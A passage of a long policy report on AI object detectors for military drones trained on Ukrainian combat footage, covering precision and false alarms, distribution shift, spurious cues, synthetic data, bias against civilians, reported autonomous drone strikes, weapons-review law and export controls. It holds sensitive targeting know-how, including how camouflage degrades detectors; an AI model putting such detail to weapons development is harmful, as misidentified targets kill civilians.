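| 20,000 | 14,000 | 1,600 | 90% |

The detector is the same in every row. If *p* is the share of objects that are targets, *r* the recall and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

precision = (*p* × *r*) ÷ (*p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × *f*).

When targets are rare, better recall does little to improve precision. In the first row, a detector that found all 1,000 targets would still have a precision of only 34%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.2% would raise precision to 78% with no change in recall. A buyer who could ask the ministry for only one more number should therefore ask for the false-alarm rate, along with the footage used to measure it.

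The table also suggests that a detector is most dangerous to civilians where few of the vehicles are military. Close to the front, where most civilians have left, a large share of the vehicles in view may be military. In a town 40 kilometres away, nearly all of them are civilian, and most alerts from the same model could be wrong. The footage in DELTA is closer to what a drone would see near the front, since crews point their cameras where they expect to find the enemy. Good precision on that footage would not carry over to a drone searching a city.

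### When conditions change

The change from front line to city is one form of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the conditions in which it is used. This shift changes the mix of objects, while others change how the same object looks. Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) review the problem for the Dutch and Swedish defence research institutes in *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*. They point out that a detector must both locate an object and identify it, and that a shift can impair either task. Many remedies come from research on classifying whole images and work less well on detectors.

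An average score can hide the damage. Suppose a detector finds 85% of vehicles in summer footage and 45% in snow, and 90% of the test frames show summer. The test gives

0.9 × 85% + 0.1 × 45% = 81%.

In January, when 90% of the footage shows snow, the same detector finds 49%. These numbers are invented, but the developers told Euromaidan Press that changes such as snow could confuse a model. Snow hides tracks and changes the contrast between a vehicle and the ground. In spring, leaves cover positions that were easy to see from above a month earlier. The Avengers archive includes several winters, so its users can train models for both conditions, but there will be no winter footage of a vehicle that first appears in June until half a year later.

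Large public tests show how much worse models can perform on unfamiliar images. Mao and colleagues (2023) built COCO-O, a collection of familiar objects in unfamiliar forms, and found that a standard detector lost 55.7% of its score on it. Many of the images are cartoons, paintings and sketches, which rarely appear in drone footage, so the drop probably exaggerates the military problem. WILDS, a set of tests published by Koh and colleagues (2021), includes one closer to military use, in which a model learned to identify land use from older satellite images and then classified newer ones. It was right about 53% of the time overall but only about 32% in Africa, the worst region.

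A British or Danish developer faces a similar problem with geography. The Avengers frames show Russian equipment in Ukrainian fields, villages and treelines. A T-72 tank looks much the same in Estonia, but the farm machinery, delivery vans and forest around it look different, and these surroundings determine how many false alarms the model raises. A partner that wants to use a model at home should collect its own footage of civilian life there, which costs far less than collecting footage of enemy tanks.

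Changing the camera can affect a model's performance as much as changing the country. A model trained on sharp digital video may fail on the noisy analogue picture from a cheap strike drone. Some newer methods try to make detectors more robust by starting from models trained on captioned photographs, but Hofmeijer and colleagues warn that most of those photographs were in colour, so the models may work poorly on thermal imagery.

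The enemy also causes shifts on purpose. After Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 drone attack on Russian air bases, Russia repainted its aircraft and laid tyres on them, according to Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War. She thought this could confuse a drone that compared a plane with a stored image of an unaltered one. Unlike a decoy, which adds a false target, the paint and tyres make a real one harder to recognise.

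Developers usually retrain their models as targets change. The Russian company Kronshtadt offers a system called Mushtra-E that automates the whole cycle, from checking new footage to putting the updated model back on the drone. It accepts only data from the user's own aircraft and comes in versions for air bases, field units and air force headquarters. The design is sensible for a war in which targets change every month, but it is less clear how well the system works. Bondar found that most of Kronshtadt's ambitious announcements had not led to systems in combat.

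### False cues

A model can also score well for the wrong reason. In 2016 Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin deliberately trained a classifier on photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier then called huskies wolves when there was snow behind them. A similar story about the US Army is probably a legend, according to the writer Gwern Branwen, who traced it through decades of retellings. In the story, the Army trained a neural network to find tanks in photographs, but the network learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones because someone had photographed all the tanks under cloud.

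Strike video contains many such cues. Besides the target's usual place near the centre of the frame, the pilot's screen may show a crosshair or a battery reading that a reconnaissance camera doesn't add. If most frames labelled "tank" come from strike drones and most empty frames come from reconnaissance drones, a model can separate them quite well using the overlay alone. Relying on either the crosshair or the tank's outline lowers the loss, so training doesn't favour the outline.

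Smoke, craters and tracks can also become cues, and they are harder to deal with because they carry some information. Tracks leading into a treeline give an analyst good reason to look there, but a detector that has learned to draw a box wherever tracks end will also draw one around a tractor.

Developers can test for false cues by changing one thing at a time. They can erase the crosshair, move the vehicle to a corner of the frame or paste it into an empty field, then check whether the detection box follows the vehicle. They can also erase the vehicle and keep everything else. If the model still detects a tank, it was using the background. One common training method cuts several images into pieces and joins them in a grid, which weakens the link between an object and its usual surroundings. Other methods train the network to produce the same internal features for footage from different sources.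 Hofmeijer and colleagues explain that this often works poorly in detectors because objects fill only a small part of each image, so the method mostly matches the backgrounds. Objects in drone footage are even smaller.

### Frames from the same flight

Memorised backgrounds do the most harm when the test can't expose them. Developers often assign frames to the training and test sets at random, for example 80% to one and 20% to the other. With footage from drones, this puts nearly every flight in both. If each flight contributed only five frames, the chance that a given test frame had no companion in the training set would be

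0.2^4 = 0.16%.

The other 99.84% have at least one companion there, so the model may do much worse on a new flight than its score suggests.

Wildlife cameras give an idea of the size of the effect. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) tested a species classifier on new pictures from cameras that had supplied its training images, and on pictures from cameras in other places. The error rate was about 19% in the familiar places and 41% in the new ones. The test pictures from familiar places were taken on different days from the training images, so the two sets were less alike than neighbouring frames of a video. The effect may be smaller for drones, because they move and record more varied backgrounds than fixed cameras.

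Putting all the frames from a flight in either the training set or the test set avoids most of this with little effort. For a stricter test, developers can hold back all the footage from one month, sector of the front or brigade. An archive that removes flight numbers and dates for security should replace them with codes, so that developers can still split the footage in these ways. The ministry has not published how it divides the Avengers frames. If it splits them by flight, saying so would make the 70% figure more convincing without putting anyone at risk.

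### Real and synthetic images

When real footage is missing, developers can generate images with a simulator or an image model. Fokkinga and colleagues improved their detector in the TNO experiment on military vehicles by adding generated images to the real ones. But this also enlarged the training set from 360 images to 2,610, so some of the improvement may come from the set's size rather than from the use of synthetic images.

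*Synthetic-to-Real Imagery Substitution and Augmentation for Multispectral Landmine Detection* (2026) separates the effect of synthetic images from the effect of training set size. The researchers varied the share of synthetic images while keeping the size of the training set constant, then tested two detectors on real images. They also compared conditions, including altitude, time of day and season. An army deciding whether to pay for more flights over snow or for a simulator needs results of this kind.

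Other comparisons have favoured real pictures. *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025) cites an experiment in which Geng and colleagues trained some classifiers on pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion and others on real pictures chosen from the generator's training data. The real pictures consistently worked better, and the generator had added nothing useful beyond what was already in that data. This suggests that a company with access to Avengers should search the archive thoroughly before generating frames from it. Generated frames are more promising for things the archive lacks, such as a known vehicle in snow.

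Realism seems to matter less than variety in synthetic training images, since Hofmeijer and colleagues report several studies in which varying the lighting, background and pose helped more. They also report that adding a small number of real images often improves a detector sharply, but leave the reason open. One possibility is that synthetic images contain false cues, such as textures that are too smooth, and a few real examples are enough to stop the model from relying on them. In one study they cite, detectors trained on real and on synthetic images differed mainly in their last layers, where the network combines edges and shapes into objects. If so, a few real frames can correct how the network combines these features without retraining it to detect edges.

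Synthetic images are also attractive as test material because a developer can change one condition, such as fog, and keep everything else the same. *Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?* (2026) examines whether a synthetic test would lead a developer to choose the same drone model as a test on real images. In a check of five scenarios, the researchers found that the synthetic and real sets differed in how common each class was, how crowded the scenes were and how large the targets appeared, all of which affect a detector's score. A synthetic test can still show that fog halves a model's recall, for example, but it is a poor basis for promising a buyer that the model will achieve 70% recall at the front.

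### People as targets

A detector can learn to recognise vehicles by their shape, and to mark a person, a rifle-like object or a pair of raised arms. But a person's legal status has no shape for it to learn. When the fact that decides this status is outside the picture, neither the model nor the annotators who label the frames can determine the status, and more training data will not supply the missing fact.

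Even a visible sign, such as the red cross on a medic's armband, may be too small to recognise. With the camera described above, a 10-centimetre cross is fewer than two pixels wide at 100 metres and reaches ten pixels only at about 17 metres. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers those 17 metres in 0.6 seconds. A better lens helps, but an armband can also be muddy or turned away from the camera, and some medics near the front leave it off for fear of attracting fire. The absence of a visible cross is therefore weak evidence that someone is not a medic.

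Surrender is easier to see but rare. Suppose drones observe 10,000 soldiers, of whom ten are surrendering, and a model recognises 90% of surrenders but mistakes 1% of the other soldiers for surrendering ones. It finds nine of the ten and raises about 100 false alarms, so only about 8% of its surrender alerts are right. Each false alarm means that a drone spares someone it could lawfully have attacked, which raises little legal concern but could put a unit under assault in serious danger. Commanders would be tempted to raise the confidence threshold until the false alarms stopped, and the model would then miss more real surrenders.

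The footage gives developers little help in training models to recognise surrender, because few clips show soldiers surrendering to a drone. Under ePoints, crews have had more reason to submit footage of strikes than of encounters that ended without one. Developers could film actors, but footage of people raising their arms in good light on a test range would introduce its own false cues.

### Bias and the case for guided weapons

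Errors can also affect some groups more than others. *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Alexander Blanchard and Laura Bruun of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), defines bias as skewed performance that leads a system to treat people differently without justification, for example because of their gender or ethnicity. The paper traces bias to society, to how developers process data and build models, and to how people use the results. An operator who trusts the system too much can launch an attack because of a modest error in the model.

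Combat footage has an obvious bias of the second kind, because nearly everyone annotators label as infantry is an adult man. A detector trained on these frames may learn that a man walking near the front is probably a soldier, and flag male civilians more often than female ones. If it wrongly flagged 4% of civilian men and 1% of civilian women, its overall false-alarm rate across equal numbers of each would be 2.5%, which would hide the fourfold difference. Developers can find such differences only if the test set contains enough labelled civilians from each group.

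More data would fix part of this, because a detector trained on images of many farmers, cyclists and aid workers will mistake fewer of them for soldiers. But in a nearly deserted village, most of the men in view may be soldiers, and a model that correctly learns this pattern can still be wrong about a man who stayed to feed his animals. SIPRI's concern applies fully here, because his sex and age don't show what he is doing.

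People can also suffer when a model fails to detect them. Studies of pedestrian detectors for cars have found that they miss children more often than adults, which makes a collision with a child more likely. If a weapon attacks people, a child the software misses is less likely to become the target. But if the software is meant to call off an attack on a truck when civilians are close by, missing the child removes that protection. A bias test therefore has to cover the task the model will be used for.

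Some experts answer that weapons with AI are likely to kill fewer civilians, and that armies should one day be required to use AI. As Kramer (2026) reports in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, they argue that even an imperfect system makes a decision before it strikes, while an artillery shell or an unguided bomb cannot detect what it will hit. CSIS's estimates offer some support, because if a unit needs two drones for a target instead of nine, there are seven fewer explosions, some of which would have happened in the wrong place.

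The argument that guidance reduces civilian harm is strongest when a guided drone replaces artillery fire on a town. It is weaker when the drone replaces one flown by a pilot, who can see the target until the last seconds and may notice a child or a raised hand. But pilots can choose to kill civilians, as the United Nations commission found in Kherson. Better steering also makes a wrong choice of target more deadly, because the drone is more likely to hit it. None of the Ukrainian performance figures include civilian harm per strike, so they don't show whether guidance has reduced it.

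### The V2U

The clearest cases of software choosing targets in combat come from Russian drones. The V2U is a small winged drone that carries a warhead of up to 3 kilograms over about 40 to 60 kilometres. Ukrainian specialists who dismantled captured V2Us found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small commercial computer. According to Bondar, the drone runs a trained version of YOLOv5, a publicly available object detector. Versions from June and July 2025 had mobile network modems, but those from October and November had no modem or other outside link.

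A drone without a link cannot receive orders, so no one can pick its target during the flight. It could be flying blindly to fixed coordinates, or its software could be choosing a target. The detector on board makes the second much more likely, and Bondar concludes that Russia has probably fielded a fully autonomous weapon and keeps developing it despite civilian casualties. Developers and analysts who spoke to Euromaidan Press at about the same time said that such weapons did not exist yet. The disagreement is partly about standards, because "Jack" doubted that anyone could make such a system reliable at scale, and an unreliable weapon can still choose its own targets in combat.

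What the V2U recognises is uncertain. Bondar writes that it detects vehicles, infrastructure and human activity by contrast, shape and motion rather than by classifying them. That is hard to reconcile with YOLOv5, which normally assigns a class to each object it detects. If the drone ignores the classes, it cannot tell an army truck from a bus, and it would identify a busy market as a good target.

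One reported incident fits that worry. In May 2025 seven V2Us left their planned route after detecting a concentration of vehicles and civilians, circled and then attacked together. Bondar takes this as evidence that the drones chose the target themselves, as a group. But a person may have redirected them, because the incident came before the versions without modems, and the drones that Ukraine examined from the following two months could still have had contact with an operator. Bondar is more cautious about whether the drones recognise each other by markings on their wings, and describes this as an inference from how they fly.

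### The deaths in Zaporizhzhia

The evidence is stronger for an attack on 6 July 2026, when about six Molniya drones flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. One hit a wall and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men. Bondar told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with self-targeting AI. In April she had written of civilian casualties from the V2U. Both statements can be true if the earlier casualties were injuries rather than deaths, or if the evidence for them was weaker.

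Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the investigation, lists the reasons to think no pilot was involved. The drones had cameras but no antennas, none was transmitting, and investigators found Jetson Orin computers inside. Nvidia confirmed the type of computer from photographs. The computer alone is weak evidence, because a drone also needs one to navigate by comparing the ground with stored images. The code on it is stronger evidence, because Ukrainian experts said its targets included propane tanks. They have not published the code, and the wreckage reporters photographed came from two other drones.

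If the account is right, people chose the petrol station as the target and left the exact point of impact to the software. Nobody has suggested that the software misidentified the three victims as targets. The drone seems to have been heading for the propane tanks and failed to avoid a wall. Its model may have recognised the tanks well, but high recall for tanks would not have protected the people standing near them. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert in Kharkiv, said that the drone had been "trained in virtual reality". If so, its developers trained the weapon on synthetic images and then tested it over a city.

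According to Fedorov, the former defence minister, Ukraine has also used Russian-occupied Crimea to test AI that selects its own targets. There are no reports of deaths from those tests.

### The reported Ukrainian test of 2024

An earlier Ukrainian test may have killed people. In June 2026 Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, described a single trial near the town of Chasiv Yar around mid-2024. Ten quadcopters flew to the front line, cut their radio links and switched to what he called "Terminator mode", in which the software was meant to find and attack any target within a set area. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that, if the report is true, this would be the first publicly reported use of fully autonomous weapons against people in combat.

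Kokhanovskyy is the only source for this account. Kyiv has not confirmed it, and Ukraine's official position is that it does not field weapons of this kind. According to InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026), he told New Scientist that piloted drones later inspected the area and found a couple of dead Russian soldiers. That the autonomous drones had killed them was an inference. Ruling out artillery or another drone would require pictures of the same spot from shortly before the test, because soldiers were dying near Chasiv Yar every day that summer.

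Two bodies and ten drones are also not enough to calculate a success rate, because some of the drones may have crashed, hit empty trenches or wounded soldiers who then left. Nobody has published how the quadcopters' results compared with those of human pilots, or what the software classified as a target. The definition of a target matters because several hundred civilians were still living in Chasiv Yar in the spring of 2024. CSIS found no full autonomy on the battlefield in early 2025, which is consistent with either a one-off trial that Ukraine did not follow up or a trial that never took place as described.

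Drones that cut their links send back no video. If one of them attacked a farmer, the developers would have no recording of the mistake to label and would train the next version of the model without it.

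## Legal review and national oversight

Preventing mistakes that no camera will record requires examining the weapon before launch. The main international rule on such checks is Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. It requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether using it would be illegal "in some or all circumstances". Lawyers call this a weapons review.

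### What Article 36 requires

More than 170 states have joined the protocol, including Ukraine, Russia, Britain and Denmark. The United States has not, but it has reviewed its weapons as a matter of policy since 1974, according to *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026). Article 36 (2016), a campaign group named after the provision, reported that some participants in UN talks considered reviews a duty under customary law, which would bind every state. Buchan (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* that the duty also applies in peacetime, unlike most of the law of armed conflict. Britain and Denmark therefore have to carry out reviews even though they are not at war, and the war does not allow Ukraine to postpone its own.

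A reviewer checks whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, as one bans blinding lasers, and whether the weapon causes needless suffering. The reviewer also has to decide whether soldiers can direct it at a specific military target and limit its effects. This last question is hard for a drone with a detector, because the warhead is ordinary but the software that helps determine where it goes is new.

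The law sets no minimum precision or recall. A reviewer must foresee what a weapon will do in normal use, and the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* explains that unreliable and opaque machine learning makes this difficult. Because a detector's precision depends on the scene below it, an approval means little unless it states where crews may use the weapon and against which targets. Buchan sees the review as a process for also advising commanders on how to use a technology lawfully, an approach that suits detectors well.

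States don't have to publish their reviews, so an outsider usually can't tell whether a state reviewed a particular weapon. The most useful public source is a compendium by SIPRI (2017), which describes the procedures of nine states based on their answers to a questionnaire. The nine include Britain, Germany and the United States, but not Ukraine, Russia or Denmark. Jevglevskaja concludes in *International Law and Weapons Review* that states have implemented Article 36 poorly.

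### Whether a dataset needs its own review

The UK Government (2016) interprets "means of warfare" to include sighting equipment, data links and software that processes target data. On that reading, a detector trained on Avengers frames needs a legal review even if it only draws boxes around objects for an analyst.

Whether the frames themselves need legal review is a harder question. A labelled image is not a weapon, and with different labels the same video could train a model that finds ambulances or unexploded mines. But Article 36 also covers study and development, and whoever writes the class list is already deciding what the weapon will attack. The most workable reading is probably that a dataset doesn't need a separate review, but that the review of any weapon trained on it is incomplete without evidence about the data. That evidence would include the class list, the label error rate,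 the number of civilians in the frames and how developers separated test footage from training footage.

Pump Court Chambers' *The weapon that changes after you field it*, a note by English barristers, advises developers that reviewers depend on them for evidence, and that a developer who organises it well sets the pace of the review. This assumes that the developer has the evidence, but on Avengers Labs the defence ministry holds the frames and wrote the labelling standards. A British company using the platform could document its model's architecture and scores in detail and still have little evidence about the labels to give a government lawyer.

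The duty to review a weapon falls on states, not companies. If a British firm trains a detector on Ukrainian frames and the British forces buy it, Britain must review it, as must any other party to the protocol that buys it. Ukraine must review whatever its own forces adopt, and it would also count as a developer of the models it is building with Denmark. But it probably has no duty to review a British product that it never receives, even if the product was trained on its platform. Ukraine may therefore have no obligation to review the weapon even though it knows the data best, and the state that must review it relies on what Ukraine chooses to disclose. Attaching a short statement about the data to each model that leaves the platform would give reviewers much of the missing information without releasing any frames.

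### When retraining needs a new review

Wood and Hamilton write that testing a retrained model can take longer than building the next version, and that small changes to a dataset can alter a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to analyse.

A hypothetical drone has a detector that recognises tanks, howitzers and military trucks. The developer retrains the detector every three weeks, producing about 17 versions a year. If a full legal review takes 12 weeks, version 5 is ready on the day the lawyers approve version 1. If crews could use only reviewed versions, their detector would always be at least 12 weeks old.

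Versions 2 to 5 have new footage but the same classes, so a regression test may be enough. *Bytes and Battles* describes this as a test that recent changes have not introduced faults or made a system perform worse. The developer could keep 3,000 separate clips of civilian vehicles and run every new version on them. A detector that wrongly marks 0.1% of such vehicles would get through without a single false alarm with a probability of only

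0.999^3,000 = 5%.

A clean result is therefore good evidence that the rate is below 0.1%, at least for vehicles and conditions like those in the clips. A computer can run the test overnight. But a developer who uses the same clips 17 times a year will end up choosing versions that happen to do well on those clips, so someone else should keep replacing some of them.

Version 6 of the detector adds an infantry class. The drone looks the same, and the software change may be a few lines of code and a new set of labelled frames. Earlier versions could mark a person only by mistaking them for a vehicle, but now the reviewer has to check how the detector classifies farmers, medics, wounded soldiers and surrendering soldiers. If it marks 70% of soldiers and 30% of civilians as infantry, then in a village with 10 soldiers and 190 civilians it would mark 7 soldiers and 57 civilians. A reviewer might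 allow its use at the front with a pilot confirming each target, but could hardly allow a drone to choose its own targets in the village.

Article 36 does not say which changes make a weapon new. One reasonable division would be:

| Change | Check |
|---|---|
| New footage, same classes | Regression test, with the results sent to the reviewer |
| New camera or thermal sensor | Field test, then a legal review if the results fall outside the approved limits |
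| Infantry class added | New legal review |
| Software chooses the target instead of the pilot | New legal review |
| Use in towns instead of at the front | New legal review of the conditions of use |

American medical regulators already let the maker of an AI device seek advance approval for a defined range of updates, along with the tests each update must pass. A weapons reviewer could approve retraining every three weeks on the same terms, but exclude updates that add new classes.

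Wood and Hamilton would instead place legal and operational advisers inside defence companies, where they could comment throughout development. An adviser might have raised the infantry class while it was still a proposal. However, each company would decide whether to ask for advice, so a company with something to hide could avoid it. The proposal would speed up the official review, but that review would still have to catch such cases.

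### What national rules say about data

The United States has the most detailed public rules on autonomous weapons. *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, last updated in January 2023, requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. A substantial change to the algorithms or the intended targets can require another senior review, so adding the infantry class would probably require one if the drone chose its own targets. In an urgent case, the deputy secretary can waive the senior review but not the legal review. The directive also repeats the Pentagon's principle that relevant personnel should have auditable data sources, but that principle gives outsiders no right to see the sources.

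The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) of 5 June ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. No new text appears to have come out by early December. The memorandum includes "data pipelines and labeling systems" in the AI technology that agencies must secure. It also says that no company should be able to materially modify a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. This clause seems aimed at keeping vendors from disabling systems, but it would also stop a contractor from installing a retrained detector without telling the government.

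Analysts disagree about how far the revision should go. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the existing definitions. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* would treat the whole kill chain, from detecting a target to striking it, as a weapon system. A detector in a system like Maven could then count as part of a weapon even though a person orders each strike. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the Senate's defence bill would write some of the directive's testing rules into law, so a defence secretary could no longer change them by rewriting the directive.

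Britain's equivalent is JSP 936, a 2024 defence ministry directive on dependable AI. It covers military AI in general, so it applies to a detector used by an analyst as well as one on a drone. Project teams have to assess ethical and safety risks, name the people responsible and show that their data suits the intended use. They would need Ukraine's help to show that the data is suitable for a model trained at Avengers Labs. JSP 936 is internal policy, so the ministry can impose it on suppliers by contract but can also waive or rewrite it.

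Ukraine has a rule on autonomous weapons but no published framework. *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, published in August 2026 by the government-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, reported that the country had no official policy on deploying AI-driven autonomous weapons, but that the defence ministry's rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify the target in the final stages. Read strictly, this would rule out terminal guidance wherever jamming has cut the link, but the ministry presumably means that the pilot must confirm the target before the drone locks on. The rule is harder to reconcile with the ministry's description of Avengers Labs, which includes models that search an area and find a target by themselves. Nothing published about the rule or Avengers Labs sets a standard for training data.

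The European Union's AI Act sets detailed rules on training data but exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever made it. Developers of civilian systems that the Act classes as high-risk must use data that is relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, and must document where it came from and how they labelled it. Privacy International (2026) lists the lack of suitable regulation among the threats that autonomous weapons pose to privacy.

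The exemption ends when a military system is put to civilian use. If a Danish company sold a version of its military detector to the police, the Act would cover that version. If the police use counted as high-risk, the company would have to document Ukrainian frames that it could not copy and perhaps never saw. The British plan to offer a military sensor to prisons raises no such problem for its developer, because Britain is outside the EU.

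### How export controls treat frames and weights

Most Western states base their export lists on the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among 42 countries to control arms and sensitive technology. Its munitions list covers software specially designed for military equipment, and "technology", meaning the specific information needed to develop, produce or use that equipment. The weights of a detector built to steer a strike drone should fall under one of these headings. Raw video of a field probably falls under neither. A labelled collection prepared for training a targeting model is a less clear case, and national licensing offices may classify it differently from one another.

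Sending controlled software or technology electronically usually counts as an export, so a British company that downloads its model's weights from Ukraine may need a Ukrainian permit. If the company installs the model in a drone and sells the drone to a third country, it needs a British licence. British officials then have to consider whether the buyer might use the drone for serious violations of humanitarian law. They look mainly at the buyer's record and would not normally ask how annotators had labelled civilians in the training data.

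Controls designed for large AI models miss detectors entirely. In January 2025 the US government announced a rule on the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, then dropped it in May. A detector with 25 million weights needs roughly 150 billion operations to train on one image once. Training on all 5 million Avengers frames for 100 passes would take

5 million × 100 × 150 billion = 7.5 × 10^19 operations,

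or less than a millionth of that threshold. For weapons, what a model was built to do is a much better basis for control than its size.

American arms rules require a foreign recipient to get consent before passing controlled technical data to anyone else. Ukraine could put the same condition in its licences, though it would be hard to enforce.

### Who can inspect, and what they can see

The defence ministry that owns a dataset can inspect any frame in it. Military lawyers can ask for evidence, but they rarely have the time or training to examine millions of labels. They therefore depend on engineers to explain the test results, and both the lawyers and the engineers work for the organisation that wants the weapon.

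The Government Accountability Office provides more independent oversight because it works for Congress, not the Pentagon. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes the office's October audit, which surveyed officials from 10 of more than 300 Pentagon AI projects, some of which identify targets automatically. Six had found risks in using their systems in the field. Four said their project requirements did not align with the Pentagon's six guidelines on responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The division that teaches these guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts.

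The project teams gave these answers and had some reason to present their work favourably, so the audit may understate the problems. Some projects were also at an early stage, and the guidelines are a non-binding memo. NPR does not report that auditors tested any model or its labels, although a buyer of a detector would want those test results most.

Parliaments can summon ministers, fund auditors and change the law, but few members see classified test results, and those who do usually can't discuss them. Courts can compel evidence after a strike, though governments may withhold it to protect national security. The International Criminal Court can investigate crimes committed in Ukraine, but when Ukraine joined in 2025, it declared that for seven years it would not accept the court's jurisdiction over war crimes by its own nationals. Lawyers dispute how much effect the declaration has, because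 Ukraine had accepted the court's jurisdiction earlier.

When countries share training, their separate restrictions can leave nobody able to trace a labelling error from the video frame to the strike. A British auditor has no power to open the Ukrainian archive, and a Ukrainian auditor has no power to demand a British company's test results. If a third country buys the drone, its lawyers may see neither the archive nor the results. Each government has a fair reason to protect its part, but none of these bodies can solve the problem alone.

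### Responsibility for a wrongful strike

Suppose the drone with the infantry class chooses its own target, 15 kilometres behind the front, and kills a farmer. The operator did not see the farmer and had launched the drone into an area the commander had approved. A war crime generally requires intent, or in some courts recklessness, so a prosecutor would have a weak case unless the operator knew civilians were there.

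The commander is in a worse position because commanders must take feasible precautions to spare civilians, and this one sent the drone where most of the people were civilians. If the weapons review had limited the drone to the front line, ignoring that limit would be strong evidence of fault. If the review included no such limit, some of the blame shifts to the reviewer and the officials who put the drone into service. The doctrine of command responsibility is of limited help because it makes commanders liable for crimes by their subordinates, and a drone cannot commit a crime.

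If the developer knew that the detector marked 30% of civilians as infantry and concealed this from the buyer, it could face a claim for fraud or negligence. If it disclosed the figure, the buyer chose to use the drone anyway. American courts often protect contractors who built equipment to precise government specifications and warned of the dangers they knew about. Developers also have limited power over how an army uses their models. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes Pentagon pressure on suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, including coercive steps against the AI company Anthropic after it refused to remove its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons.

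The annotator is the least likely person to deserve blame. An annotator who labelled a farmer as infantry because the list of labels had no other class for people was following instructions. Whoever wrote the list and whoever accepted the dataset without checking it had more control. The state that supplied the data could be responsible for assisting an unlawful attack, but only if it knew enough about the circumstances. A ministry that licenses many companies will seldom know about any particular strike.

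Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, argues that existing law governs human decisions and that new rules must reach beyond individual intent. The farmer's case supports this argument for criminal law, since several people contributed to the death and perhaps none intended it. The argument is weaker for states. Under the First Additional Protocol, a state is responsible for everything its armed forces do and may owe compensation for violations, even if it cannot identify a guilty individual. But an honest and reasonable mistake may not violate the law. A claim would then depend on whether the state took proper precautions, and a missing review or an ignored test result could decide it.

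*Responsible by Design* (2025), by GC REAIM, an international commission that the Dutch government set up, recommends building legal compliance into a system from the start of development. For shared data, that could mean a signed record at each handover of who chose the classes, who accepted the error rate and who approved the area of use. Investigators would then know whom to question, though the record would not prove who was guilty.

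### Oversight during an invasion

Ukrainian developers have a serious case against long reviews. As a hypothetical example, if 5,000 attack drones flew towards Ukrainian cities each month and an updated detector raised the share that interceptors stop from 80% to 82%, a three-month delay would let 300 more drones through. UNITED24 Media says that interceptors account for nearly 30% of aerial kills, and puts the success rate of those with AI assistance as high as 95%. Russia would not wait for legal reviews to finish, and if Ukraine were defeated, it would lose the institutions that could investigate anyone's mistakes.

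Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, told the outlet that a country facing an existential threat "will use whatever means possible". He also called the human-in-the-loop requirement "a nonsensical argument", because operators are under pressure to defer to the machine. This objection undermines both Ukraine's main safeguard and the remedy its critics favour most. It applies best to a person who approves a stream of machine suggestions, and less to a pilot who finds the target on video and then locks on to it, because the pilot is making more of a decision.

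American officials make a similar argument, but it is much less persuasive from a country that is not being invaded and has time to test. In a January speech that NPR quotes, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment".

The case for oversight is strongest when models are widely distributed. If 20 companies train on the same mislabelled frames and each sells 5,000 drones, 100,000 drones may have the same error. The ministry can correct the frames in a day, but it can't recall a model from a drone that another government owns, and an offline drone will keep its old weights until someone updates it by hand. Reviews can also save soldiers' lives, because a detector that fails in snow wastes drones and leaves soldiers without the support they expected.

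The law allows Ukraine to review weapons quickly, but it doesn't exempt Ukraine from reviewing them. An interceptor that attacks unmanned drones over open country endangers few civilians, so a short review and regular regression tests should be enough. These should mainly check that the interceptor doesn't mistake crewed aircraft for targets. Ukraine should accept a delay, even during the war, for a drone that selects human targets without a pilot, because an error can kill someone the army is trying to protect. Most products fall between these two cases, including vehicle detectors that a pilot supervises.

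Britain and Denmark have time for fuller reviews of the same models because neither country's immediate survival depends on using them. They could also lend Ukraine lawyers and test engineers, which would reduce its review backlog and let them see how the data used to train their own weapons was labelled.

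## International rules and proposals for military datasets

No treaty requires Ukraine to show its partners how annotators labelled its footage, or requires the partners to ask. Some political commitments on military AI mention data, but they leave each government to judge its own compliance.

NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021. In 2023 the Netherlands hosted the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which produced a Call to Action. The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at the same summit. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239, its first specifically on AI in the military domain.

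| Text | Legal force | Supporters | Content on data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 79/239 | Recommendation | 159 states voted for it, Russia and North Korea against | No specific rule, but international law applies throughout an AI system's life |
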